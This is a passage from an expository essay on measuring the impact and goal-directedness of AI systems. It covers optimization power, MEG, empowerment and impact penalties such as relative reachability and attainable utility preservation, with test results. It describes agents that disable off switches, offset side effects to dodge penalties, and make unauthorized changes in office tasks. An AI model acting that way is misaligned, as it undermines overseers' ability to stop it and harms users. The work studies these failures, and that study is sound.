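| Number of storms on each coast | no difference in what is expected | 9 more on one coast, 3 fewer on each of the others |

Only the number of storms that hit each coast distinguishes the two acts. By chance, all 12 storms would hit a coast named in advance in only 1 in 4¹² seasons, or about 1 in 17 million, so the steering represents 24 bits of optimization power.

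An AI could still steer within these classes. Suppose each coast has ten equal stretches, with a large city on one of them. The AI could send each coast's 3 storms to that coast's city without changing any coast's count. All 12 storms would hit cities by chance in one season in a trillion, so the AI could exert about 40 bits of optimization power with no measured impact.

Dividing the coasts into smaller stretches would expose this. The drawback would be smaller than the first row of the table suggests if the AI estimates first and then subtracts, because the AI can't predict where normal cooling will send the storms. But finer classes include trivial effects that it can predict. The air behind the data center will certainly be warmer, and a measure that treats all classes alike could score that as high as a flooded city.

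A measure based on the number of storms on each coast also gives the same result whether all 12 go to a crowded coast or an empty one. Preferring the empty one requires information about where people are and a judgment that they matter more than empty beach. Any choice of classes involves a judgment like this. For example, using average temperature instead of the positions of molecules assumes that nobody cares where a particular molecule is.

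Arbital makes the same point about which variables to protect. This is a problem for the whole approach, which was attractive because "have fewer side effects" might be a simple idea that an AI could learn without a full account of human values. A contributor to *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures* replies that a measure can depend on human values, as long as it is easier to design than an AI that learns human values in general. The contributor cites RLSP, which learns what amounts to an impact measure from the AI's starting state, without any further human input. Requiring only that the measure be easier to design is reasonable, since "count floods, not molecules" is much easier to specify than everything people want.

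### What chaos leaves behind

John Wentworth, who devised the example of the million-bit password, thinks that some of the classes follow from physics. *The Plan − 2025 Update* describes a gas as many small molecules bouncing around in a box. Each collision multiplies any uncertainty about their velocities. After a short time, only the total energy, the number of molecules and the size of the box help to predict the gas. This is true for a human, an alien or a superintelligence, because none of them can measure the starting state perfectly.

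*maybe insensitive functions are a natural ontology generator*, also by Wentworth, explains why so little survives. Take a random rule that turns a million input bits into one output bit, and suppose someone knows the rule and all but 50 of the input bits. The unknown bits allow 2⁵⁰ possible inputs, and the rule assigns each an output as if by a coin flip, so almost exactly half the outputs are 1, with a typical deviation of ½ ÷ √(2⁵⁰), or about 0.000000015. Knowing the other 999,950 bits gives less than a quadrillionth of a bit of information about the output. Almost all rules with many inputs behave like this, and chaotic systems come to behave like them over time. Conserved quantities such as energy are exceptions, because the system doesn't amplify uncertainty about them.

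In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), Filan asked whether natural abstractions were related to measuring impact by how much an act changes what agents can achieve. Wentworth said they were directly related. In a large world, most things are far away, so most possible goals mainly concern distant things. Only a few facts about any object have effects that reach that far, so averaging over many goals picks out those facts. If so, an impact measure could count changes in whatever survives over distance and time, without a list of human concerns.

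This idea works well for the ice age, which changes the energy of the atmosphere, and for the butterfly, whose effects become indistinguishable from noise. It also handles hurricanes better than one might expect, because although the air soon loses any trace of which coast a storm hit, a destroyed city leaves ruins, archives and a displaced population.

Counting only the differences we can detect today works less well for harm that leaves no trace. If someone poisoned a Londoner in 1850 and nothing now shows that the victim ever lived, the murder has no impact that anyone could detect today. Conversely, a small change in Io's rotation might last for ages without mattering to anybody.

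The theory is also incomplete. According to Wentworth, it helps identify which information survives but is much less help in working out how to represent that information or what laws relate the surviving quantities. Most things people care about lie somewhere between a gas's energy, which lasts, and the position of a single molecule, which soon becomes unpredictable. Wentworth has no general way to measure where they lie.

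A reader of *The Plan − 2025 Update* objects that some concepts depend on the kind of mind that uses them, so "love" and "humor" may come naturally to humans but not to an AI. If so, physics would supply classes such as temperature and pressure, which are enough to identify an ice age, but someone would still have to tell the AI that a hurricane on a crowded coast is worse than one on an empty coast.

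## What a measure needs to tell influence from targeting

Well-chosen classes show how large an effect is, but not whether anything was aiming at it. A measure that tells the two apart needs five features:

- Someone has to name the target before seeing the result, or thirty coin flips can earn 30 bits.
- The baseline has to leave out every system that pursues the target, or a standby backup makes a strong optimizer look idle.
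- The comparison has to be between probabilities, over a chosen set of variables, or every flap of a wing counts as a large effect.
- Someone has to disturb the system on the way to its result, because a thermostat makes up for a disturbance and a bomb doesn't.
- Someone has to change either the system's goal or the consequences of its actions, and see whether its behavior changes to match.

The last of these needs more explanation, because researchers have built definitions and measures around it.

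### Changing what actions lead to

A rock may happen to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. A plumber's plug blocks it just as well. If the pipe were wider, the plumber would make a bigger plug, but the rock would stay the same size.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which contains the rock example, defines agents as systems that would act differently if their actions had different effects. Its main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the chosen side only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing left gets it with probability 0.3.

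Suppose the experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, or makes the ice so slippery that the mouse usually slides to the side it didn't choose. Either change makes left the better choice. A mouse that switches to the left is choosing sides to get the cheese, while one that keeps going right may just like going right. The experimenter keeps the change in place over many trials so that the mouse can learn about it.

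Two more experiments show what the mouse is trying to get. If its position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, it stops responding to changes in the ice, so position matters to it only as a means of getting cheese. If its choice no longer affects anything, it also stops responding to the cheese's location.

Kenton and colleagues turn these experiments into an algorithm and prove that it correctly identifies the decisions and goals in a system. The proof assumes, among other things, that every agent responds optimally to every change and that the experimenter can alter any relationship in the system. The second assumption is feasible in a simulation but not in an economy. The proof also excludes agents that share a goal. If a human and a robot share a goal, the algorithm merges them into one agent, and it would presumably do the same with two machines that back each other up.

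The definition excludes some machines that do steer. Kenton and colleagues don't count a thermostat as an agent, because if someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would keep switching it on and the room would get colder. They do count the thermostat together with its designers, who would have built it differently if they had known about the heater. Similarly, they count the process that trains an AI, but generally not the trained AI once its weights are fixed. But a language model should count if it can read about a change and adjust its plans without retraining.

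A thermostat responds to a change of goal, set through its dial, but not to a change in the effects of its actions. A measure of targeting should therefore accept either kind of response. Rocks, bombs and bottle caps show neither. They have no goal setting to change, and a bomb would still explode if explosions constructed buildings instead of destroying them.

Changing a system's goal is easier than changing the consequences of its actions, but the effect is harder to interpret. Kenton and colleagues point out that changing almost any variable in a system changes its outcome, so a changed outcome alone doesn't show that someone has found the variable that sets its goal. The outcome should move to the new target, and it should do so for several targets named beforehand.

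### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

Kenton and colleagues give a yes-or-no answer. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) propose a measure that comes in degrees. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it. They measure how much attributing goals helps, and call the result *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG.

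Suppose a mouse sees whether the cheese is to its left or right and goes toward it 80% of the time. The calculation starts with a family of imaginary mice that want cheese and differ in how reliably they go for it, but are otherwise as random as possible. Such a mouse chooses action d with probability

π(d) = exp(β U(d)) ÷ Σ exp(β U(d′)), summed over all available actions d′.

U(d) is how good the action is for the goal, and β is the mouse's reliability. A β of 0 gives a mouse that moves at random, and an infinite β gives a perfect one. One then picks the β whose predictions fit the real mouse best, and compares those predictions with pure guessing among the n available actions:

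MEG = average of [ ln π(chosen action) − ln(1/n) ].

The best-fitting imaginary mouse also goes toward the cheese 80% of the time. Its average log-probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50, and guessing between two options gives ln ½ = −0.69. The difference is 0.19 nats, or about 0.28 bits. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 0.69 nats, or 1 bit, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 1 bit, because the goal of avoiding cheese explains its behavior equally well.

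Like optimization power, the score is lower for easy targets. MacDermott and colleagues computed it for the best policies in a 4-by-10 grid with a cliff along one edge and a wind that sometimes blows the agent toward the cliff. The score was 37.8 when the goal was one square long and between 16.8 and 21.4 when it was two to four squares long. Many policies reach a large goal, so reaching it is weaker evidence of aiming.

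MEG alone doesn't rule out a bomb as goal-directed. A bomb that could fail to explode but never does gets the full 1 bit for the goal of producing rubble. The calculation uses only how a system behaves in its usual circumstances. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing those circumstances, as Kenton and colleagues do, might separate true goals from accidental ones, but they leave this to future work. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes similar tests, in which researchers alter an agent's environment to see how robustly it pursues a goal. They also look for information about the goal in the agent's internal activations.

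### Targets that a system cannot affect

MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system has no goal-directedness toward a quantity it cannot affect. If every way of acting gives the same expected result, the most random way of getting that result is to act completely at random. The only model left in the family is then random guessing, so the difference is 0.

With a perfect backup, the toy steerer's goal-directedness toward the top four outcomes is also 0, however well it steers. The theorem is stated for quantities with no causal link to the system, and the steerer does have a link to its target. But the proof requires only that the expected result is the same whatever the system does, and a backup that corrects every miss ensures this.

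For the Go player with a champion in reserve, terrible moves bring in the champion, who wins more often than the player does. So if the goal is a win for that side, the player does worse than a random mover would. MacDermott and colleagues mention a version of MEG that is negative for any system that does worse than random, and the player could not score above 0 on it. The removal test has almost the same flaw.

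One remedy is to do the calculation in the baseline model after removing every system that pursues the target. Another is to look at an earlier outcome. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect a distant outcome only through a nearer one, it is at least as goal-directed toward the nearer one. So one could measure a room's temperature a minute after a window opens, before a slow standby thermostat has reacted. But the goal-directedness score means less as the outcome gets closer to the system's own actions, because any system that always does the same thing in the same situation can get the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly that.

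Rajcic and Søgaard use similar cases to criticize MEG. In one, a mouse walks around a grid that contains no cheese. Every strategy is equally good, so a mouse searching for cheese looks like a mouse wandering at random. MEG gives both mice a score of 0, but Rajcic and Søgaard object that 0 is also the highest score any behavior could get, so all behaviors are equally goal-directed. In another, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. They say that whether this mouse counts as a collector of black holes depends on how one sets up the model.

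Like the black hole, a target with a perfect backup comes about whatever the system does. The criticism is right that a score of 0 doesn't distinguish a system without a goal from one whose goal is out of reach or would be achieved anyway by something else. MacDermott and colleagues accept much of this. They interpret the score as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides, and warn that a system may have goals even without such evidence.

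Rajcic and Søgaard also describe two mice that compete for the same cheese. Each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, and the computation needed to solve such problems grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This can make the measure hard to compute for systems that back each other up, but it doesn't change what the measure means. The cases do show that anyone who reports a score should also report the variables and the model behind it.

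Some of the trouble comes from mixing up what a system pursues with what it can achieve. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by dividing a system's gain over random behavior by the gain it could have made:

GD = (R − R₀) ÷ (R* − R₀).

R is the system's average result, R₀ is the result of acting at random, and R* is what the system would achieve if it made full use of its abilities. In tests in spring 2025, language models stacked blocks of unknown height, and R* was estimated from how well they did each subtask separately. Most of the models fell short of full use, often because they took too few measurements of the blocks. With a perfect backup, all three results are equal, so GD is 0 ÷ 0, which is undefined. That is better than a score of 0 because it shows that the experiment cannot answer the question.

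*Math for AI safety* (2026) lists precise definitions of "goal" and "belief" as work still to be done. In the meantime, it points to the *time horizon*, the difficulty of the hardest tasks at which an AI system succeeds about half the time, which reached about sixteen hours in May 2026. The time horizon measures success on tasks that somebody else chose, and it doesn't require a definition of "goal".

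### Influence without a target

Measuring empowerment doesn't require a goal. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) introduce the concept in *Empowerment* by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew than not. Most people would say yes, even with no bottle to open, because a corkscrew adds to what they could do.

The definition treats a system's actions as messages and the later state of the world as what the receiver gets. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel:

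E = max [ H(S) − H(S | A) ], over all ways of choosing actions at random.

H is entropy, S is the later state, A is the action, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains about S once the action is known. If each action has one certain result, empowerment, E, is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable results the system can reach. An agent in a maze that can step in four directions or stay put has log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, in an open area. In a dead end it can only step back or stay, so it has 1 bit. These numbers depend on what the agent could do, so an agent that never moves has as much empowerment as one that races around the maze.

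For a chaotic system, empowerment depends on how precisely one knows the starting state. Suppose a butterfly can flap in 1,024 ways, numbered 0 to 1,023, and flap k adds k × 2⁻⁴⁰ to the starting number of the doubling map. After 30 doublings, this addition has grown to k/1,024, so each flap puts the result in a different one of 1,024 equal intervals. If the starting number is known exactly, the butterfly can reach 1,024 distinguishable results and has 10 bits of empowerment.

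If the starting number could be anything, the final state is equally likely to be in any interval, whichever flap the butterfly chooses. H(S) and H(S | A) are both 10 bits, so empowerment is 0. Knowing the first 37 binary digits of the starting number narrows the final state for each flap to eight neighboring intervals. H(S | A) falls to 3 bits, so empowerment rises to 7 bits.

Salge and colleagues state that distinguishing the starting states more finely never lowers average empowerment. They also note that empowerment can be zero when one ignores the differences between starting states, even though it is positive on average when one knows the starting state. A real butterfly knows almost nothing about the relevant digits, so only an observer with perfect information would credit it with 10 bits.

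A coarse description of the results also lowers empowerment. If the only possible results are a tornado or no tornado, the butterfly has at most 1 bit of empowerment, even with perfect knowledge of the starting state.

Noise acts much like unknown digits. *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues, 2023) shows that for small actions, empowerment depends on how sensitive later states are to the actions, and in a chaotic system this sensitivity grows with time. But in the paper's approximation, random disturbances grow in the same way as the effects of the actions. In the doubling map, a random disturbance of up to 2⁻³⁵ at the moment of the flap spreads over 32 intervals by step 30, which leaves the perfectly informed butterfly with about 5 bits instead of 10.

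Calculating empowerment also requires choosing variables. The capacity could be infinite with exact measurements and continuous actions, so *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) adds noise to what the agent observes. It also gives the agent a "sensor" that selects the parts of the future state the agent seeks to control.

A controller that seeks empowerment can appear to have a more specific target. Tiomkin and colleagues programmed a weak motor to push a pendulum toward whatever state had more empowerment. The motor swung the pendulum back and forth, brought it upright after about 13 seconds and kept it balanced there, although nobody had rewarded it for that. Near the top, a small push has the largest effect on where the pendulum goes next.

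### Six measures and six cases

The table compares six measures. A measure of targeting should be low for the butterfly, the bomb and the bottle cap, and high for steered chaos, the Go player and the thermostat. The butterfly has 1,024 possible flaps, while the bomb and the bottle cap can each either work or fail. Steered chaos is the controller that reads ten digits and nudges the doubling map into one interval. In the first four cases, there are either 1,024 equally likely outcomes by default or a default chance of 1 in 1,024. The Go player has a champion in reserve, and the thermostat has a standby that checks the room.

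| Case | Removal impact | Yudkowsky's bits | Flint's test | Bostock's score | Goal-directedness (MEG) | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butterfly | 0 | chance level | fails | no steady value | 0 | 10 bits if the start is known, 0 if not |
| Bomb | 0.999 | 0, or 10 if someone names rubble | fails | 0 | 1 bit | about 1 bit |
| Bottle cap | 0.999 | 10 | fails | 0, or positive if one freezes its pushes | 1 bit | about 1 bit |
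| Steered chaos | 0.999 | 10 | passes while the controller keeps correcting | positive | 10 bits | 10 bits |
| Go player | 0.29, toward losing | 14 | passes, at least against weaker opponents | 0 or below | 0 or below, if signed | about 0.15 bits |
| Thermostat | about 0 | high | passes | near 0 | 0 | about 0 |

The Go player's empowerment is the capacity of the channel from their choice, to play well or at random, to who wins. With the champion in reserve, playing well wins 70% of the time and playing at random wins 99%, so the capacity is about 0.15 bits. Without the champion, the rates are 70% and almost 0, and the capacity is about 0.5 bits. The champion therefore reduces the player's influence on the result without making them worse at Go. The player scores at most 0 on Bostock's measure because a player who repeated old moves against new replies would soon play terribly, and the champion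 would step in and do better.

Flint's test gives the right verdict in all six cases, but it judges the whole room and doesn't show which thermostat is at work. It also counts a ball in a bowl as an optimizing system. Yudkowsky's measure in bits gives the wrong verdict for the bottle cap, and for the bomb if someone names rubble as the target. Both errors disappear if we also check whether the system behaves differently when its goal or the consequences of its actions change. The controller of the doubling map will hit a different interval if someone gives it a different target, the thermostat will hold a different temperature if someone turns its dial, and the Go player would choose other moves under other rules. The bomb and the cap don't respond to either change. But six cases are not many, and researchers devised some of them to defeat earlier measures, so a new case might well defeat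 this combination too.

### Why one number cannot do both jobs

One might still hope for a single number that is high for both large effects and strong steering. The argument against it has three premises:

1. A single number puts systems in order, from less to more.
2. A measure of impact has to put the toy bomb at least level with the toy steerer, because the bomb changes the probabilities of outcomes slightly more.
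3. A measure of targeting has to put the steerer above the bomb, for the target named in advance.

No single order can satisfy both the second premise and the third.

Someone could avoid the first premise by packing two numbers into one, such as by alternating their digits, but the size of the combined number would be meaningless. Rejecting the second premise means counting only impact that serves a goal, so a catastrophic accident would have no impact. Rejecting the third means letting the ranking depend on the result, which gives the bomb 10 bits for producing rubble. None of these options is attractive. The argument also works without the bomb, because a steerer with a standby backup has an impact of 0 but the same optimization power as it has without the backup.

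Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, make a similar distinction for practical reasons. They grade AI agents separately on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality, and present the grades as a profile of each system instead of adding them into a total.

Another way to seek a single number is to measure the change in *expected utility*, the average value of the outcomes to the system in question. This depends both on a goal and on a comparison with a baseline. *Optimisation Measures*, a sequel to the forum post *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, shows what comes of it. The post considers a finite set of outcomes, a default distribution, an achieved distribution and a utility function, and sets six conditions for a score:

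- Small changes in the inputs change the score only slightly.
- Multiplying all the utilities by a positive number doesn't change it.
- Adding a constant to all the utilities doesn't change it.
- It is zero if expected utility is the same as by default.
- It is higher whenever expected utility is higher.
- The score of a distribution is the average of the scores of its outcomes.

The post proves that any score that meets all six conditions is the change in expected utility, measured in some unit. The sixth condition gives each outcome its own score and makes a distribution's score the average of its outcomes' scores. The fifth requires these averages to rank distributions exactly as expected utility does. A theorem by von Neumann and Morgenstern then implies that the outcomes' scores are their utilities, apart from a choice of unit and zero point, and the fourth condition sets the zero point.

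In the toy world, suppose the top four outcomes are worth 1 and all others 0, and the unit is the gap between best and worst. The steerer scores 1 − 4/1,024, or 0.996, and the bomb scores −0.004. This score can't replace impact, because it is almost zero for the bomb. It can't replace optimization power either, because the steerer's score, like its impact, is already close to its maximum.

The post calls this an impossibility result because its seventh condition requires the score to be "interesting and not weird", and expected utility fails that condition by being nothing new. Whether a score meets this condition is a matter of judgment rather than mathematics. The post leaves open whether a clever choice of unit that depends on the default distribution could give something interesting, and it describes the theorem as only moderately strong evidence against the project.

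The fifth condition is the easiest to doubt. A reader compares two ways of making money, a menial job and an armed robbery in which the robber gets away. If the job pays more, the condition requires it to score higher, although the robbery seems harder to pull off. Yudkowsky's measure in bits violates this condition, as well as the first and the fourth.

Scott Garrabrant, another researcher, suggested giving up the condition about averages instead. Garrabrant's score is the smallest disturbance of the default distribution that would have done at least as well. The post measures disturbance by a quantity called the KL divergence,

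Σ P(x) log₂ [ P(x) ÷ P₀(x) ], summed over all outcomes x,

where P is the achieved distribution and P₀ the default. The steerer, which spreads itself evenly over the top four outcomes, causes a disturbance of 8 bits, and nothing smaller would have done as well, so it scores 8. A machine that always lands on the third-best outcome causes a disturbance of 10 bits and also scores 8, since all four top outcomes are worth the same. The other 2 bits are wasted. The bomb also causes a disturbance of 10 bits, but it gets no positive score, because it lowers expected utility. Someone who knew only the 8 could not tell the two machines apart, and someone who knew only the 10 could not tell the second machine from the bomb.

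## Impact penalties: how they work and what tests have found

Designers can restrain an AI system by penalizing its impact without changing its target, as in Armstrong and Levinstein's formula. This *impact penalty* gives the agent a reason to pick the least disruptive way of doing its task.

In the standard example, from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a robot rewarded only for moving a box will probably knock over a vase in its way. The designers could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but they would need another for everything else in the room. A general penalty on changing the environment would also protect things that nobody thought to list. The paper's rationale is that side effects will probably be bad on average, because they disturb a status quo that may reflect human preferences.

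Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward at each step as

r − β d(s; s′).

Here r is the reward for the task, s is the state the agent has brought about, s′ is the baseline state, d measures how far apart they are, and β is the weight of the penalty. β has to be small enough to allow some damage. Breaking a vase and breaking eggs are both irreversible, but a robot can avoid the vase by taking a few more seconds to cross the room, while it can't make an omelette without breaking eggs. β should therefore make the penalty larger than the value of the few seconds and smaller than the value of the omelette.

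The two best-known methods since Armstrong and Levinstein's don't need a long list of variables because they measure what the agent could still do after acting.

### Three baselines and how each goes wrong

The simplest baseline is the starting state. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate its flaw with a restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, the starting state cannot be restored. An agent penalized for every departure from that state therefore has a reason to take the sushi off the belt, even if its task is only to walk across the restaurant.

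A second baseline is full inaction, the world as it would be if the agent had never acted. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent isn't penalized for it. But suppose the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt that would carry it over the edge. With full inaction the vase breaks, so an intact vase counts as a departure from the baseline. The agent can collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to avoid the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues call this *offsetting*. Naiff and Goel (*Low-impact agency*, 2023) point out that some offsetting is welcome, since a robot that opens the door to fetch groceries should also close it.

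*Stepwise inaction* compares the world with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action. The agent is penalized once for rescuing the vase, when it also gets the reward, and from then on the intact vase is part of the baseline. This baseline fails when doing nothing is dangerous. If a car's driver does nothing on a winding road, the car crashes. An AI driver would therefore not be penalized for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway.

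Stepwise inaction can also miss delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole at the next step, and by the time it breaks, the baseline already includes its fall. The usual remedy is to simulate the world after the action and the world after inaction, with the agent inactive from then on, and compare the two futures.

### Relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues first consider measuring impact by how hard it is to return to the baseline state. This measure reaches its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so the agent gets the same penalty for breaking a hundred vases as for breaking one.

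Their own measure, *relative reachability*, covers every state. Let R(s; x) be how easily the agent can get from state s to state x. It is 1 if the agent is already there, falls a little with each step needed, and is 0 if the agent can never get there. The impact is the average loss of reachability:

d(s; s′) = (1/n) Σ max( R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0 ), summed over all n states x.

Suppose a robot can walk anywhere in a room with two vases, and the number of steps doesn't matter. Breaking one vase rules out the half of the states in which that vase is whole, so d is 0.5. Breaking both leaves a quarter of the states, so d is 0.75. Each broken vase increases d by less than the one before. In a room with a hundred vases, breaking the first adds 0.5, and breaking the other 99 adds less than that in total. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting the states, because people care about some of them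 much more than others.

Irreversible harm can be minor, as the broken vase shows. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, judge a loss by how much of the benefit of past human activity it undoes. By that standard, a robot that breaks a vase has done worse than no robot, but the loss is far from catastrophic.

Relative reachability differs from a penalty on lost empowerment because it counts lost states whatever the agent gains. Empowerment also depends on how many futures an agent can reach, but if the agent replaced the sushi on the belt with a vase, it might lose some futures and gain as many others. Its empowerment could stay the same, and it would then receive no penalty for destroying the sushi. A follow-up to the work on relative reachability, *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), rewards the agent for remaining able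 to do tasks it might get later. Naiff and Goel note that this is equivalent to relative reachability in deterministic environments.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace the states with a set of auxiliary goals, which are goals other than the agent's task. Let Qᵢ(a) be the most reward the agent could collect toward goal i if it took action a now and then pursued that goal as well as possible. Let ∅ be the null action. The agent's reward for a becomes

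R(a) − λ × Σ | Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(∅) | ÷ Σ Qᵢ(∅), with both sums over all auxiliary goals i.

R(a) is the reward for the task and λ is the weight. Dividing by the second sum turns the total change into a share of what the agent could achieve by doing nothing. The method is called *attainable utility preservation*.

The example below applies it to the vase, using made-up numbers. The robot can walk straight through the vase or go around it, and it has three auxiliary goals.

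| | Do nothing | Walk straight | Go around |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for the task | 0 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Goal 1: keep flowers in the vase | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Goal 2: keep the floor clean | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Goal 3: reach a charger on the far side | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Total change in the three goals | 0 | 13 | 1 |
| Change as a share of 20 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.05 |

Walking straight is worth 1 − 0.65λ and going around is worth 0.7 − 0.05λ. The two are equal when the weight λ is 0.5. Below that weight the robot breaks the vase, and above it the robot goes around. Above a weight of 14, going around has negative value, so the robot stays where it is. If walking straight were the only way across, the robot would still do it at any weight below about 1.5. At a weight of 1, the robot would therefore go around the vase if it could, but would break it if that were the only way across.

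The auxiliary goals don't have to include what the designers really want. Turner and colleagues argue that breaking a vase interferes with every goal that involves vases, so protecting a varied set of goals tends to protect the designers' real goal too.

The method penalizes gains as well as losses, which is why the robot in the example is penalized for getting closer to the charger. This matters when the agent is about to be shut down. Disabling its off switch would greatly increase what it could achieve, and a penalty on losses alone would not apply to that. Krakovna and colleagues note, however, that penalizing gains can also discourage desirable changes.

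### Tests in gridworlds

Researchers first tested these methods in *gridworlds*, small boards on which an agent moves one square at a time. In a puzzle from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a box blocks the agent's way to a goal. The agent can take a short route by pushing the box into a corner, where it stays forever, or a slightly longer route by pushing it aside. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses the puzzle for language-model agents, lists a visible score of 45 for the short route and 43 for the long one. A hidden score, which the agent never sees, is only 35 for the short route.

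Krakovna and colleagues combined each baseline with each measure of difference and tested the results on the box, the sushi and the vase on the belt. They averaged over 20 runs and rescaled the hidden score so that 1 was the best behavior and 0 was the bad behavior being tested for. An agent with no penalty scored 0 on the box, but 0.8 on the sushi and 0.98 on the vase, so only the box tests whether a penalty prevents damage, while the other two test whether it causes any.

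Relative reachability and attainable utility both scored 0 on the sushi with the starting state as baseline. With full inaction as baseline, relative reachability scored 0 on the vase, unless it ignored the number of steps and counted only losses. Both measures did nearly as well as possible on all three boards with stepwise inaction. But for each combination, the researchers tried eight weights between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one with the best hidden score. A designer who doesn't know which side effects to expect would have no such score for choosing the weight.

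Turner and colleagues used five boards, 30 randomly generated auxiliary goals and a weight of 0.67. The table shows which agents achieved the best outcome on each board. All the agents except the one with no penalty planned ahead with a perfect model of the board.

| Agent | Box in corner | Bumping into a person | Disabling the off switch | Putting the vase back on the belt | Blocking a pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
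| No penalty | fails | fails | fails | passes | passes |
| Relative reachability, full inaction | passes | passes | fails | fails | passes |
| Attainable utility, starting state | passes | passes | fails | passes | fails |
| Attainable utility, full inaction | passes | passes | passes | fails | passes |
| Attainable utility, stepwise, losses only | passes | passes | fails | passes | passes |
| Attainable utility, stepwise | passes | passes | passes | passes | passes |

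This compares design choices more than the two measures. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it also used stepwise inaction and counted gains.

A version that learned by trial and error, without a model, failed the off-switch test because it looked only one step ahead. Shutdown came after two steps, so an agent that did nothing for one step could still disable the switch at the next. For a goal of staying switched on, the penalty for disabling the switch immediately is therefore 1 unit, instead of about 250 for the whole future that the agent gains.

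Five random auxiliary goals were enough to protect the box, which supports the idea that goals overlap. Reaching the goal square ended the run and left the agent unable to pursue any auxiliary goal, so the scaled penalty was exactly 1, as large as the reward. With any penalty weight above 1, the agent never went to the goal square.

### SafeLife

Gridworlds each have dozens of states and one possible side effect. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder test built on Conway's Game of Life, and warned that both measures needed more research before anyone could apply them to large, changing worlds. An agent walks through a big grid of living cells and earns reward for jobs such as growing gray cells in marked areas. The reward ignores the green cells, which are fragile. The agent can disturb a moving pattern by approaching it, because no cell next to the agent can be born or die.

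In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested attainable utility preservation in SafeLife. The game has billions of states, too many to learn a value for each, so they had the agent wander at random for 100,000 steps, trained a network to compress what it saw into a single number, and made that number the only auxiliary goal. The agent spent a million steps learning to pursue this goal, then usually trained on its real task for 3.9 million steps while the penalty's weight rose from 0.001 to 0.1. The side-effect score compared the green cells at the end with those that would have been there without the agent.

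The penalized agent's side effects, compared with those of an agent trained in the same way without a penalty, varied by task:

- In the easiest growing task they were 27.8% as large.
- In a task of removing red cells they were about 75% as large, with similar reward.
- In a growing task with more green cells they were 63% as large, and the agent earned less reward.
- In a growing task where new cells kept appearing at random they were 39% as large, and the agent earned 11% more reward.

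A cruder penalty counted every cell that differed from the starting state. With it, the agent protected the green cells better in the second and third tasks but usually earned less reward. Where new cells appeared at random, the agent wandered erratically and usually earned no reward. As in the sushi problem, the penalty included changes the agent hadn't made.

Turner and colleagues could not explain why one auxiliary goal worked well and four or eight worked worse, the opposite of what happened in the gridworlds. The results were again sensitive to the penalty's weight. At 0.5 the agent became more cautious, and at higher weights it stopped moving. Most of the results come from agents tested on the eight levels they had trained on. When every episode took place on a new level, side effects rose but stayed below those of the unpenalized agent. The penalty also doesn't prevent serious mistakes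 while the agent is still learning.

### Language-model agents

*AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (Osogami, 2025) argues that impact measures apply only to relatively simple worlds such as gridworlds, because they require observing the state of the world, which nobody can do completely in the settings where advanced agents work. Osogami would instead limit how many actions an agent may take in a row without a human, since its actions are always observable. The criticism applies well to relative reachability. Its exact form compares every pair of states, and Krakovna and colleagues called it intractable beyond gridworlds. Tests in SafeLife show that attainable utility can work in larger worlds, but in 2020 Turner and colleagues wrote that it was still untested in settings the agent can only partly observe.

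Side effects are common among today's agents. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 language models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. The models made unauthorized changes in 15.2% of 2,211 runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. The rate was highest, at 38.8%, for ambiguous requests, such as one to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email when she had sent two. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) tests coding agents for the same problem, which it calls "harmful success". The office test needs a list of permitted changes for every task, work that impact penalties should make unnecessary.

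Other researchers score actions instead of states. *POLAR* (2026) describes a score for how far an agent can undo each use of a software tool. An action gets the full score if another tool can reverse it, a partial score if another tool can only compensate for it, and zero if it uses something up permanently or has effects outside the system. The score applies the idea behind reachability without requiring a list of all possible states.

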